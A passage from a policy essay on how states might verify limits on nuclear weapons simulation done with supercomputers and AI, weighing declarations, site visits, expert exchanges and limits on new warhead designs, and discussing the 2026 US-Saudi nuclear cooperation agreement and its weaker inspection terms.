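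The laboratories are also buying computers designed for both AI and simulation. NNSA (2026) presented plans in July for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware, which commercial AI developers also use. Los Alamos intends to use Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for unclassified research. An inspector could distinguish the two by their networks and authorized users, but hardly by their chips.

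Civilian work at weapons laboratories also complicates verification, because a fusion project, for example, gives a laboratory a legitimate civilian reason to run a large simulation. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in the Energy Department's $5 billion programme to speed up research with AI. The topics include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

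Most nuclear weapons complexes have substantial simulation capabilities, but outsiders know the most about the American one, according to Moritz Kütt's chapter on weapons production and research in Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*. In November 2020, American weapons laboratories ran five of the world's twenty fastest supercomputers. In the 1990s Russia wanted programs that could analyse old test data and simulate thermonuclear explosions. France was building up its own simulation programme, and Britain relied heavily on American facilities.

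In the best-known report on China, *The Wall Street Journal* said in January 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, had obtained American-designed chips at least a dozen times since 2020, despite having been on a US export blacklist since 1997. The purchases show that the export ban didn't keep the chips from the academy, but not what it calculated with them or whether it used AI. India's reported use of AI, mentioned earlier, is in missile production rather than warhead design. Negotiators should not judge who is ahead by counting announcements, because American laboratories publicise purchases that others may keep secret.

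### Measures these states might accept

The mildest measure is a declaration in which a state names the supercomputers it uses for warhead work and says that the purpose is maintenance. Mona Dreicer, in another chapter of Göttsche and Glaser's book, suggests that states could begin with narrow declarations that nobody can verify, and add detail as they gain confidence. The United States already publishes much of what a first declaration would contain, so making one would reveal little new information.

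But a declaration of how a state divides its computing time would mean almost nothing. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer runs at about 1.8 exaflops, or 1,800 petaflops. If the laboratory declared that it spent 99 per cent of the machine's time on maintenance, the remaining 1 per cent would average:

1,800 × 0.01 = 18 petaflops

That is at least 18 times the claimed speed of Simorgh, the Iranian supercomputer that worried Gorwitz and colleagues. Nobody outside the laboratory could check the percentage, and the laboratory would decide what counted as maintenance.

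In an appendix to Dreicer's chapter, Sébastien Philippe proposes that a state could hand over a detailed declaration in a secure form at the start and reveal its contents gradually. For computing, this would stop a state from changing its account later. If in 2030 it revealed an entry stating that it had used four computers for warhead work in 2027, other governments could compare that entry with their own intelligence. The entry might still be false, but the state would have committed to it before knowing what the others had learned.

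Inspectors would next make the "familiarization visits" that Kütt describes, touring a site to confirm its declared purpose and status and perhaps to check a list of essential equipment. In an active weapons computing centre, they would see cabinets, cooling pipes and guards, but no screens. Like the American officials who visited exported computers, they could confirm where the machines were but not what they calculated.

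Kütt also suggests that computing centres could disclose which programs they run, to show that none of them simulates a nuclear explosion. He proposes this for laboratories that have given up weapons work, along with open publication of all their research and more foreign staff. The disclosure would not suit an active laboratory, which runs such simulations lawfully and would regard even the programs' names as sensitive. His advice to practise first at closed facilities is more immediately useful. For example, a laboratory could let foreign inspectors watch it retire an old supercomputer after wiping the disks. The inspectors would gain experience with seals, serial numbers and power sensors without getting near current secrets.

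Weapons scientists may find exchanges with their foreign counterparts easier to accept than inspections. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories jointly developed systems of cameras and sensors for monitoring weapons stores, which shows that rival laboratories can work on monitoring without trading designs. They could now test power sensors together on an unclassified computer and compare general methods for detecting errors in AI surrogates. Detecting these errors is in everyone's interest, because a government that believed a faulty surrogate's warning about its warheads might feel it had to resume testing. However, the exchanges would produce no evidence of compliance, and the less advanced side might learn something that improves its weapons.

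A limit on new designs would do the most to restrain an arms race. Inspectors could check compliance by monitoring the work a state has to do outside a computer, such as testing a device, flying a new missile or producing new warheads. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors operated sensors at the Votkinsk factory in Russia and examined the missiles that left it. A new agreement could use similar monitoring at the gates of a warhead plant, with information barriers to protect the designs. It would have to set up inspections from scratch, since New START has expired.

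Even physical evidence can be ambiguous. American laboratories carry out subcritical experiments, which use small amounts of nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Frank von Hippel, a former White House science official, objected in the 1990s that satellites and seismometers could not distinguish these experiments from tiny nuclear tests that the test-ban treaty prohibited. He wanted the United States to consider doing the experiments above ground and to let others verify that they were subcritical. Negotiators would face a similar argument over whether a modified warhead counts as new.

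| Measure | What other states could learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of purpose | Which computers the state says it uses for warheads | How it really divides their time |
| Visits without access to data | Whether a declared site exists, or has closed | What the computers calculate |
| Exchanges between experts | How the other side handles shared technical problems | Any breach of an agreement |
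| Limits on new designs | Whether the state tests, builds or deploys something new | Designs that exist only as files |

Limits on new designs deserve priority, although they will be the hardest to negotiate. A state could store an unbuilt design and gain a head start if the agreement collapsed, but other governments could notice when it began production. Expert exchanges and visits to retired computers could start much sooner. A promise never to use AI in warhead simulation would add little, because weapons laboratories could go back to conventional simulation software.

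### Unequal rules and the Saudi agreement

Under these arrangements, states without nuclear weapons would open their computers to inspectors, but nuclear-armed states would not. The NPT provides a legal basis for the difference, but many governments see their promise never to build a bomb as half of a bargain. India's foreign minister said in 1995 that states with nuclear weapons were supposed to stop refining and developing them in return, and that this balance "was never honoured", according to Ghose's *Negotiating the CTBT*. India was poorly placed to invoke the bargain because it never joined the NPT, but many of the treaty's members make the same complaint.

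Terms also differ among states without nuclear weapons. The US nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, signed in July 2026, omits the Additional Protocol at Saudi insistence, according to Mintz and Sharp's *Key Questions to Prevent Enrichment and Verify Compliance* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) explains that the IAEA will apply separate bilateral safeguards, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. Inspectors will have no right to visit undeclared sites. If a Saudi university modelled centrifuges without American involvement, these safeguards would not cover it.

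On 8 December, the Senate voted 50 to 49 to reject an attempt to block the agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). The vote left the agreement on course to take effect on 14 December (Inquisitr, 2026, *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49*).

*The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026) gives a more favourable account of the terms. Saudi Arabia may not enrich uranium above 5 per cent without American consent, the United States may not transfer secret data on weapons or on producing nuclear material, and Washington gets something close to a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. These restraints are real, but they depend on the United States being the supplier, so they give Washington no control over software that anyone can download.

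Supporters in the Senate argued that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China. Saudi Arabia could refuse the Additional Protocol because it had another seller, while Iran, under sanctions, has fewer alternatives. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran has consistently refused to be singled out for restrictions. If American negotiators asked Iran for an Additional Protocol and a computing clause, the Iranians would ask why Saudi Arabia had accepted neither. The Americans could answer that Iran once had a secret weapons programme. That is a good reason for stricter terms, but the Iranians could reply that Saudi Arabia's crown prince has threatened to build a bomb if Iran does.

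The Saudi agreement will make it harder for Washington to present strict inspection as a normal condition of nuclear cooperation, though it didn't cause Iran's refusal, which dates from 2021. The next buyer may ask for the same terms, and would then have even less reason to accept inspection of its computers.

Nuclear-armed states could reduce the inequality by accepting some of the same inspections at civilian sites. The five nuclear-weapon states already have voluntary safeguards agreements, and the United States has an Additional Protocol for its civilian nuclear programme. They could also declare their large civilian computing centres and let the IAEA visit a few each year. The host states should pay for these visits, because the agency has little money for checking civilian machines such as American weather computers. Companies in other countries could then no longer complain that only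 they had to let inspectors see their computers.

That would leave the weapons laboratories closed to inspectors. A limit on new warhead designs would be a bigger concession, and it might win some support even without a deadline for disarmament. In August 1996, India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, told the Geneva conference that India was not asking for a rigid timetable, only for a commitment that could start negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons.
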